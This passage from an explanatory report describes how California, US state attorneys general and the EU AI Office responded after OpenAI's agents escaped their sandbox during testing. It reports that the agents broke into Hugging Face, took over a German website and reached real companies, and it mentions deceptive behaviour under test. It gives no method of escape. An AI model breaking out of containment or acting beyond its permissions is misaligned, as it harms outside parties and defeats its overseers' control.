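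A later OpenAI finding weakens that argument. Its models' tendency to attack the systems around them could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. A partner that builds its own product on the same model writes its own instructions and may not get the same protection. Copilot Designer had a similar problem in 2024, when the relevant safeguards were in ChatGPT, not in the model Microsoft was using.

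A partner also can't learn from the published investigations how well OpenAI's managers responded. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident, but the groups agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its handling of the breach, according to Mission Local.

### How governments responded

California's reporting law, SB 53, did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. A state official told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes deceptive behaviour that a developer was deliberately testing for, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI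 wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

Other states relied on their existing powers. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, including any internal complaints about safeguards. They also demanded that the company not punish employees for reporting unlawful or harmful activity. A partner would not see those records unless the states published them or used them in court.

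The European Commission received at least one incident report from OpenAI that the public did not have. In early September journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May. A Commission spokesman then said that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The article does not report him saying when it arrived.

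In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's break-ins because it had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the office was still assessing their replies in early December, and that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. Those investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

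*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real companies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Much may depend on whether each model was already on sale when its agents got out. If the exemption applies, a lab would have no duty under the Act to report such an escape to the AI Office, and its partners might again have to wait for the lab's announcement.
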